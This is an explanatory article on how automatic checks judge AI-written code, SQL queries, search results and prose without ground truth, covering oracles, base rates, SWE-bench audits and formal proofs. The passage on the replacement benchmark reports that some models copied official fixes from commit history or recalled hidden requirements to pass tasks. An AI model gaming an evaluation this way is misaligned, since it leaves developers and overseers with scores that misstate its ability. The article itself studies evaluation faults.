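# Judging code, SQL, search and prose without ground truth: where automatic checks fail and what human labels add

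## What an automatic check compares, and what it can miss

An automatic check of AI output is a program that evaluates what a language model has produced, such as code or prose, without a person having to read it. Software engineers have used tests this way for decades. Automatic checks are now used much more widely, because models write programs, database queries, search queries and prose faster than people can review them, and because developers train models on the results of the checks. Usually no correct answer is available, so the check compares the output with something else, such as a few worked examples, an older answer or a list of rules.

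Suppose a manager at a subscription business asks an AI model how many customers the firm lost last quarter, and why. The model counts them with a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from a database. It writes a short script that merges duplicate accounts and breaks the count down by region and price plan. It then searches the support tickets for complaints from people who left, and writes a memo.

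Programs can check a fair amount of this. The database will reject a query that names a table it does not have, and a one-line rule can flag a count larger than the whole customer list. A program can run the script on a small made-up table and compare the output with a result somebody has worked out by hand. It can confirm that every ticket the search returned is from the right quarter and from a customer on the lost list. It can also compare the figure in the memo with the figure from the query, and check that each quoted complaint appears word for word in its ticket.

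All of these checks can pass on a memo that misleads the manager. Perhaps the query counted only cancelled contracts, but the manager also meant customers who kept a contract and stopped ordering. Perhaps the made-up table had no customer who left in April and came back in May. The search may have used only the terms "cancel" and "refund" and missed a ticket that reads "we have moved everything to another supplier". The memo may attribute the losses to a price rise because customers complain about price in tickets, even though most of those who left never wrote one.

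### The vocabulary of checking

*Ground truth* is the verdict or answer that counts as correct for a task, however someone arrived at it. For the manager, it would be the number of customers lost, in the manager's own sense of "lost", and their actual reasons for leaving. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues treat ground truth as a "conceptual oracle" that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

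An *oracle* is any procedure that decides whether an output is correct. In testing, it is the program or person that supplies the expected result. Barr and colleagues define it as a partial function, so it may return no verdict for some outputs. *Veritas* (2026) compares several systems that write checks for AI agents' tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the system whose finished checks judged solutions best ranked near the bottom because a third of the candidate solutions got no verdict.

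A *specification* states what an output must do, but it may leave out part of what the requester wants. The manager's one-line question is a poor specification. A *reference answer*, or gold answer, is a human-written solution that a check compares outputs against. A *proxy signal* is an easy-to-obtain measurement, such as the share of tests a program passes, used in place of the human verdict it should predict.

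An automatic check can make two kinds of error. A *false accept* passes a wrong output, and a *false reject* fails a right one. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses the older names "miss" and "false alarm". The terms "sound" and "complete" are best avoided because the literature uses them in opposite ways. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it makes no false accepts, while Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it makes no false rejects.

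### Three gaps between the wish and the verdict

Between what a person wants and what a check compares there is room for error in three places, which call for different remedies.

The *wording gap* is the difference between what a person wants and what somebody wrote down. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another might drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. The request can reasonably be read either way, and a check written for one reading will reject a program that correctly implements the other.

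Writing the request in a formal language doesn't close this gap. Lahiri describes a model-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required that the result contain only elements found in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty result would have met both conditions, and could even have been mathematically proved to meet the specification. The specification also needed to require that every shared element appear in the result. An automated test of the specification caught the omission, but only because there were worked examples to test it on. Lahiri stresses that only the user can settle whether those examples reflect what the user meant.

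Sometimes asking the user is enough, and sometimes there is no settled answer to ask for. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes this precise. Let $R^*$ be the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. The shortfall then splits into two parts,

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u,$$

where $\delta_r$ comes from context that exists and is missing from the prompt, and $\delta_u$ from matters of taste or judgment that have no fixed value. Code with a complete specification has neither. Code with an ambiguous one has only $\delta_r$, and a clarifying question can remove it. Creative writing has $\delta_u$, which no amount of context removes. On this scheme the manager's count is fixable, since the manager can explain what "lost" means, while the quality of the memo is only partly so. As evidence Majumdar compares the best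 scores on published benchmarks. Where progress on mathematics benchmarks has levelled off, the top scores are near perfect; most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum. That fits the theory, though noisy grading of prose would produce a plateau as well.

The *coverage gap* is the difference between what somebody wrote down and what a finite check tests. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs. Trying them all would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second, so test suites cover only a handful. A proof covers every input, as Lahiri notes, but it needs a formal specification, and writing one brings back the wording gap. Testing a SQL query on a particular database leaves a coverage gap too. A query that wrongly includes the firm's internal test accounts still returns the right number on any database that has none.

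The *reference gap* is the difference between the one reference answer a check uses and the many outputs that would also be right. It occurs even in arithmetic. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) includes a problem about the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure. The reference answer is 448/15625, and a rule-based checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672, which is exactly the same number. How often this happens depends heavily on how the checker is configured. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted anywhere from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference.

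*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems in a set of real exam questions had a single-term numerical answer that simple rules could check. Across a mix of other subjects, the share was 45.4%. A reference answer still helps when rules fail, because comparing an answer with a good reference is easier than finding its mistakes unaided. But the reference answer can also be wrong. One study found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of question-and-query pairs for SQL.

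The coverage gap causes false accepts because a thin set of tests passes wrong work, while the reference gap causes false rejects because a narrow reference excludes correct work. The wording gap can cause either. Gupta and Joshi's survey finds the same pattern: answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and tests err mostly by accepting incorrect programs. They also note that the type of error depends on who built the check. In the *Veritas* comparison on Terminal-Bench, model-written checks erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official checks more often accepted wrong ones. On another benchmark, giving the check-writing agent more evidence and domain rules, without guidance on how to write checks, made its verdicts worse because it added requirements that correct solutions did not meet.

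All four pieces of the manager's answer have all three gaps, but in very different proportions. Coverage is the biggest gap for code. The wording gap matters more for SQL, because a short question in business language has to become an exact condition on columns, and a query based on a wrong reading runs as smoothly as a correct one. Search has an extreme coverage problem. If the model returns 60 tickets out of 40,000, checking those 60 can't show what the search missed, and somebody would have to read the other 39,940 to find out. The memo could be written well in countless ways, so a single reference is nearly useless, and its quality depends partly on who reads it.

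### Where checking is easy

A sudoku has none of these gaps, because its rules are exactly what the solver wants to satisfy. A program can check all nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, plus the printed clues, in well under a second. It needs no reference solution, so it accepts any grid that obeys the rules. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) graded their sudoku problems by the rules because a puzzle may have more than one valid solution.

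Factorisation is similar. A single multiplication confirms that 8,633 is 89 times 97, but finding those two factors takes more work. For large enough numbers, the difference is so great that RSA encryption relies on it, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out.

Some tasks are no easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and good test cases spare a reader from going through the code. In most everyday work, though, nobody has done that preparation.

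Wei's main claim is that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning runs through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. An automatic check can supply the scores. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

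- people agree on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the verdict tracks real quality closely
- solutions can be ranked, rather than only passed or failed

The manager's request does well on speed but badly on agreement and on tracking quality. Fast checks exist for every part of it, but they don't measure what the manager wants.

Wei's claim has considerable support. Models have long done better where checking is easy, and the standard explanation, given in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, is that training on checkable rewards favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar distinction in a podcast interview quoted in Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, naming a Mars mission, a discovery like CRISPR and a novel as hard to verify.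 Wei's own evidence, that most popular benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved them, is weaker than it looks. Wei also says that a benchmark without easy verification would struggle to become popular, so hard-to-check tasks had little chance of entering the sample.

A layperson who tries out a website can verify that the pages they clicked on worked, but not whether the site leaks private messages or would crash under a million users. This is the coverage gap again, and it is easy to overlook. Wei, for example, writes that building a site like Instagram takes a team years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works.

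### What a pass is worth

If an output passes a decent but imperfect check, how likely it is to be right depends on the check and on what share of outputs were right to begin with.

Call the share of right outputs $p$, the base rate. Let $s$ be the true-accept rate, the share of right outputs that pass, and $f$ the false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs that pass. Right outputs that pass make up a share $ps$ of the total, and wrong outputs that pass make up $(1-p)f$. So

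$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a check passes 95% of right outputs ($s = 0.95$) and 10% of wrong ones ($f = 0.10$), and a model produces 2,000 outputs. On a moderately hard task where 30% of outputs are right ($p = 0.30$), the check passes 570 of the 600 right outputs and 140 of the 1,400 wrong ones, so 570 of its 710 passes are right, or about 80%. On a harder task with $p = 0.05$, the same check passes 95 of the 100 right outputs and 190 of the 1,900 wrong ones, so only 95 of its 285 passes are right, or about 33%.

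| Base rate $p$ | Share right among passes | Share right among fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.003 |

The top row has the opposite problem. Where the model is nearly always right, a third of the outputs that fail are fine.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a version of the formula that is easier to remember, with the chance of being right written as odds, $p/(1-p)$. A pass multiplies the odds by $s/f$, which here is 9.5. At $p = 0.05$, a pass raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 1 to 2. Being 95% sure of an output on that task would take odds of 19 to 1, which requires a ratio of 361. With $s$ still at 0.95, the check could let through only one in 380 wrong outputs. On hard tasks, reducing false accepts matters far more than raising $s$, since even an $s$ of 1 would only raise the chance that a passed output is right from 0.33 to about 0.34.

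A second check multiplies the odds again, which would raise the hard case to about 0.83, but only if the two checks make independent mistakes. Running the same test suite twice adds nothing, and neither does a second suite that misses the same errors.

The same arithmetic applies, with the roles swapped, to a check that looks for rare errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) studies tools that look for fabricated references in papers, where perhaps 2% of entries are fabricated. At that rate, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool were correct, which implies a ratio of roughly nine, close to the one in the example above. The most aggressive tools caught at least 87% of the fabrications, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags were correct.

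If an output that passes has only a 0.33 chance of being right, the check is a bad final verdict but a rather good filter for a human expert. The expert reads 285 outputs instead of 2,000, finds one right in three instead of one in twenty, and loses only five of the hundred good ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes designing checks for this job by first capping the share of valid solutions the check may reject and then removing as many invalid ones as possible. A check can also be used to let the model try again until an output passes. Lu and colleagues show that, with unlimited retries, accuracy approaches the share of passes that are right, so the improvement is that share minus the model's own accuracy. In the example, the gain is 50 percentage points at $p = 0.30$ and 28 at $p = 0.05$.

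When the check is itself a language model, $s$ and $f$ vary with the problem and with the model that wrote the answer, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers on 12 benchmarks. The judges recognised a smaller share of the correct answers on hard problems, so $s$ fell along with $p$. Errors from stronger models were also harder to catch. Stronger models make fewer errors, which helps, but a pass can become much less informative. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator and 17% from a strong one. For the strong generator, $f$ is therefore 0.83, and even with $s$ at 0.95 a pass would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by only about 1.1.

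The check alone doesn't give the two rates. Someone has to establish which outputs in a sample are right, then use the correct denominator for each rate. The treasure-island study reports that a model judge wrongly accepted 168 of 500 mathematics answers, a rate of 33.6%. That is a share of all 500 answers, while $f$ is a share of the wrong ones. The judge also wrongly rejected 81 answers, so at least 81 were right and at most 419 were wrong, which means $f$ was at least 0.40.

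## What passing tests shows about code

Code is the easiest of the four kinds of output to check by machine, because a computer can run it. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with an expected result. Running the program takes little effort, but knowing what the result should be is hard. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*.

### Where the expected result comes from

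In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs she called "non-testable", for which either no oracle exists to check the output or working out the right output another way is impractically hard. That covers a lot of ordinary software. People write a program to simulate a bridge or total a million invoices because they don't know the answer and can't easily get it another way.

Finding inputs to test is much less of a problem than deciding whether an output is right. Barr and colleagues note that researchers have worked on generating inputs automatically for nearly four decades, with considerable success, but that this doesn't help a tester judge the output. The expected result can come from a formal specification or from another artefact, such as an earlier version of the program, that the tester assumes is correct. A few failures, such as crashes, are faults in almost any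 program and can be recognised without an expected result. Otherwise a person has to judge the output. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 dealt with oracles based on formal specifications, which practitioners seldom write. Only 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle, which is the usual situation in industry.

Last quarter's version of the script that merges the manager's duplicate accounts would be a poor oracle because it may contain the same bug. A person can work out the right answer by hand for the small made-up table, but not for fifty thousand rows.

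Even with a free supply of expected results, the coverage gap remains. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, put this in a formula. Suppose a program goes wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and a tester draws $k$ inputs at random. Then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ tests pass}) = (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

If a bug affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests will all pass about 90% of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests, each with its own expected result.

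Real testers choose their inputs, so the formula is too pessimistic about familiar kinds of bug. A tester who suspects trouble with empty lists will try an empty list. The formula is more accurate for bugs nobody has thought of. Java's standard binary search used to find the middle of a range by adding the two ends and halving the sum. On arrays of more than about a billion elements the sum could overflow, and the bug survived for nearly a decade because no test used an array that large.

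### Grading a SWE-bench task

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for AI coding agents, gets its expected results from developers who have already fixed the bug. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

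The model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and a snapshot of the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It returns a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The *regression tests* already pass on the old code and must still pass afterward, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The median task has 51 regression tests. A patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

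The tests check existing behaviour fairly broadly but do little to check that the reported problem is fixed. In 60% of tasks, only one test has to change from failing to passing.

This is a clever way around the oracle problem, since an expert who understood the code has already decided what it should do. But that expert wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, and nobody had reason to check whether every other good fix would pass them or every bad one would fail.

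### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI noticed some of these problems early. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and published the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers adopted this set as a standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

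OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team re-checked every fault they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring implementation details that a correct fix need not share. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, covering functions that were not in the problem description. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

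One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. A user reported in an issue that its diagram-drawing component, pyreverse, ignored type hints. In the user's example, a class had an argument `a` marked as `str`, and the diagram should have shown `a : String`. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem without defining a function with that name gets an import error before any test in the file runs.

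The audit's example of a wide test concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. It finds the values of $x$ for which

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p.$$

When $p$ divides $a$, `nthroot_mod` left out the solution $x = 0$. The issue gives the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, whose roots should include 0. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and extended the function to composite values of $p$. The benchmark's tests cover all three issues, but its problem description covers only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing root correctly but failed the remaining tests.

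These cases need different repairs. The pylint task has a reference gap, and a better test would check the diagram and ignore function names. The SymPy task has a wording gap. Its tests are reasonable for the whole pull request, so the repair is to add the two missing issues to the description.

Passing a test that enforces arbitrary details is suspicious, because the model may have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

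### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks drawn in a similar way from the histories of other projects. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

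For this audit, an automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each task, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the whole set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1% of the whole set. Neither review could find broken tasks that the filter had missed, so the true share may be higher.

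Some of the faults are very small. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

Other faults let bad patches pass. The engineers named thin tests, which an incomplete fix can pass, as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The agents put the figure at 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Thin tests are probably harder to notice because a wrong patch that passes produces no error message to investigate.

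In eight months the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, at most 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that top score must have come from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task by guessing or remembering a hidden requirement, or by submitting an incomplete fix that the tests don't catch. Some models had also copied the official solution from the project's commit history.

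### Wrong fixes that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the tests in SWE-bench Verified harder to pass in order to find false accepts. They first identified the code that each official fix affects and had a model write tests for the parts the existing tests never ran. Then they had a model write plausible but wrong variants of the official fix that could pass the existing tests, and added tests to catch these variants.

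The top 30 agents on the leaderboard produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. About one in five of those patches (2,184) failed the strengthened tests. The leading agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In one Django task, the code has to hand a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the official fix converts the password to a string. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already a string. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed that test, but failed a new test with a non-string password.

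It isn't clear that all 25 were wrong. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and an auditor looking for narrow tests might well object to the new one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that an inspection of all 500 tasks found 53 in which the added tests enforced behaviour specific to the official fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before counting rejections. The figure of one in five therefore depends on many judgments about what each issue required, which anyone strengthening a test suite has to make.

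### What maintainers would merge

In an open-source project, a maintainer reads a patch and decides whether to merge it, even if it passes the tests. For a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. The reviewers did not know whether a patch came from a model or a person.

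Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, the researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate scores 50%. The adjusted merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below test scores on average. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

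The maintainers' main reason for rejecting a patch was that it did not resolve the issue properly, that it resolved the issue but broke other code, or that it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A patch of this last kind is a false accept if ground truth means "worth merging", but not if it means "behaves correctly". The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality.

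The researchers do not take the result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again, and better prompting might remove many of the complaints about style. The review conditions were also somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers had to work without the automatic checks that normally accompany a pull request. Test scores seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but the difference shrinks to well within the noise when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

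### Why counts of false rejects differ so much

The maintainer study seems to contradict OpenAI's first audit. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch, or 3.7%, compared with 59.4% in OpenAI's audit.

Most of the difference comes from which tasks each group examined. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and a task with an unfair test is very likely to be among those. If the audit's 82 flawed problems were the only ones in SWE-bench Verified, they would make up 16% of its 500 tasks. The 27 issues were the ones that came up in a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample that small, one hit would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

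The two groups of reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests would reject at least one correct fix. The maintainers judged a particular patch, and a patch that fails an unfair test may well have other faults.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimate how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified have unfair tests, meaning tests that could reject a reasonable correct fix. They had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests, and they counted a task as unfair only if both models judged it so. On held-out tasks that earlier human reviews and agent results had sorted into fair and unfair, the pair flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. Across the whole benchmark, they flagged 23%. The rate was 5% among tasks that at least 90% of the top 30 agents solve and 85% among tasks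 that none of them solves.

This follows from base rates. A weak model fails mostly because its patches are bad. As models improve, they write fewer bad patches but the unfair tests remain, so false rejects make up a growing share of failures. A failure on SWE-bench Verified was decent evidence against a patch in 2024 but is much weaker evidence now.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the unfair requirements and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests; 61% now passed. Some of these are wrong, because looser tests also let more wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected were wrong. If every patch among the 61% were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. The stronger tests of Yu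 and colleagues lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. The two kinds of error are similar in size and partly cancel out, so an agent's overall score could be roughly right even though the verdicts on many individual patches are wrong.

### Tests that models write

If developers' tests are too few and too strict, a model might write better ones. The main risk is that it will infer what the code should do from the existing code.

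In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, on 36 real Java bugs. They took a test that exposes each bug, removed the assertions (the lines that state the expected result), and asked the model to fill them in. A good assertion fails on the buggy code and passes on the corrected code. The models wrote good assertions 41% of the time when they saw only the rest of the test, and 54% of the time when they also saw the whole buggy class. In the second condition, their tests failed on the buggy code 71% of the time but passed on the corrected code only 58% of the time. So a fair number of the tests that appeared to catch the bug also failed on the corrected code.

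Hiding the code from the model may help. In a pilot on ten other Java bugs, five models wrote test oracles from plain-language requirements alone, and the oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test. Ten bugs are too few to establish much, and accuracy varied a lot between bugs.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026), a newer benchmark for model-written tests, runs each test suite on a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones for the same issue, and scores how well the suite separates them. This is more useful than only checking that a test fails on the old code and passes on the official fix, because a test tied to that one fix also passes the check. The benchmark kept 619 of its initial 1,144 tasks, dropping some because the bug was too easy to reproduce and others because the official tests were weak or depended on the implementation.

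### What a proof settles

The strongest remedy for the weaknesses of testing is formal verification, which covers every possible input instead of a sample. Somebody writes a specification in a mathematical language, and the programmer or model supplies a proof that the program always meets it. A small piece of software called a proof checker then confirms each step. A program that violates the specification has no valid proof, however rare the bug, so the term $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ no longer applies.

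Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should demand such proofs, and they use a SymPy bug to show what a proof can catch. A derangement is a rearrangement of a list in which no element stays in its original position. SymPy's function for generating derangements compared each candidate with the sorted version of the list instead of the list itself. The two are the same when the input is already sorted, and the project's tests passed. A specification of a few lines in Lean, a widely used proof language, requires that, for any list, every candidate the function accepts differ from that list at every position. The corrected code meets this condition, but the old code accepts [1, 0] as a derangement of itself.

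Amrollahi and colleagues wrote similar specifications for five other SWE-bench bugs, with a median length of 28 lines. All six examples came from about twenty attempts and were chosen for clarity, so they show that the approach can work on real code but not how often it would.

The same paper measured how well models could write the proofs themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs for 342 small tasks from two Lean benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. When a program passed its tests, the model that wrote it had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove it wrong.

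| Outcome | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

Of the 382 programs that passed their tests, the models proved 66 correct and none wrong. This is not evidence that the tests missed bugs. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the unproved programs are probably correct, and present the figure as a measure of how often a model can support its code with a proof. The figure mostly reflects how weak those models were at writing proofs.

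That weakness has largely gone. VeriContest, published in May 2026, is a set of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with an expert-reviewed specification. At its launch the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of the solutions correct on the first attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems derived from the problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). They used a different proof language and allowed repeated attempts, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they also ran Opus 5.5 in the original proof language on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed on only one.

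Models can now also prove facts about larger bodies of code, at least when the code is already in Lean. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a subset of VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of proofs from whole Lean repositories. A typical SWE-bench project is harder to verify because it spans many Python files and changes stored data as it runs, and the tools for stating and proving facts about such code are still being developed.

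### Checking the specification

Code that has been proven to meet its specification can still be wrong if the specification doesn't fully state what was intended. In Lahiri's example, a result that is always empty would meet the specification. Models have become very good at proving, but they have been much worse at writing specifications than programs. On VeriContest in May, GPT-5.5 wrote working code from the description for 92% of the problems and an acceptable specification for 48%. The October proofs started from specifications that experts had reviewed.

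The weakest possible specification is `ensures true`, which places no condition on the output. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a verifier will accept it. Less extreme cases are easy to miss. One problem in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) requires pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex specified only that the numbers not both be even, a condition that (3, 6) meets.

Specifications can also be too strong, and the same specification can be too strong in one respect and too weak in another. *Spec-Harness* gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The model-written specification was too strong because it excluded valid inputs such as "+". It was also too weak because it required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" would have met it.

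When a model can see a faulty program while it writes the specification, it tends to copy the fault. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases in which a verifier approved an incorrect program against a model's specification. The program had misled the model in over half of these cases, and in 82% of them for GPT-5.5. Fewer were due to specifications that were simply too weak. These false accepts were much rarer than specifications that failed verification, but they are worse because the wrong program now comes with a proof. The Java assertions had a similar problem, and the obvious precaution in both cases is to write the check from the requirement before showing the model the code.

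To catch bad specifications, *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) has one model translate the specification back into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model judge whether the translation and the request express the same guarantee. Another method is to run the specification on worked examples, which is how the omission in Lahiri's example was caught. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites evidence that this catches errors that model judges miss. Serbanuta and colleagues, who had to restate every VeriContest specification in a new form, validated 658 of the 1,007 by running them against the benchmark's test cases. Agents reviewed the others, partly by sampling. Part of the confidence in the proofs therefore depends on a finite set of tests and on whether their expected results are correct.

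A proof would not have helped with the `nthroot_mod` task either. A specification for that function has to state which values of $p$ it covers, which could be the primes or all positive whole numbers. A model that proved its fix correct for every prime would still have failed the hidden tests, which also covered composite values. The issue doesn't settle which values to cover and a proof checker can't, so someone who knows what SymPy's users need has to decide.

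## What a matching result shows about a SQL query

A faulty SQL query is even harder to notice than faulty code, which often crashes or prints obvious nonsense. The query usually runs and returns a tidy result. Suppose the manager's query counts lost customers by joining the customer table to the contract table. Customers with two cancelled contracts now appear twice, so the query reports 1,412 lost customers when the firm lost 1,236. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, call such failures deceptive because the number is plausible enough for people to accept and act on.

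Text-to-SQL systems translate plain-language questions into SQL queries. To evaluate these systems, researchers compare each generated query with a gold query that a person wrote for the same question. Over the years, they have made this comparison stricter and found that the gold queries are often wrong.

### Comparing text, then results

The crudest comparison checks whether the two queries have the same text. It rejects many correct queries because SQL offers many ways to ask for the same thing. For example, the conditions `region = 'North' AND plan = 'Basic'` can go in either order, and a join can often replace a nested query. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Spider, an early text-to-SQL benchmark, used a looser match that ignored literal values. That also let wrong queries through, since a filter for more than 10 likes would match one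 for more than 1,000.

*Execution accuracy* ignores the text and compares results. The grader runs the generated query $P$ and the gold query $Q$ on the database $D$ that comes with the benchmark, and passes $P$ if both return the same rows. Over $N$ questions,

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{rows}(P_i(D_i)) = \mathrm{rows}(Q_i(D_i))\big],$$

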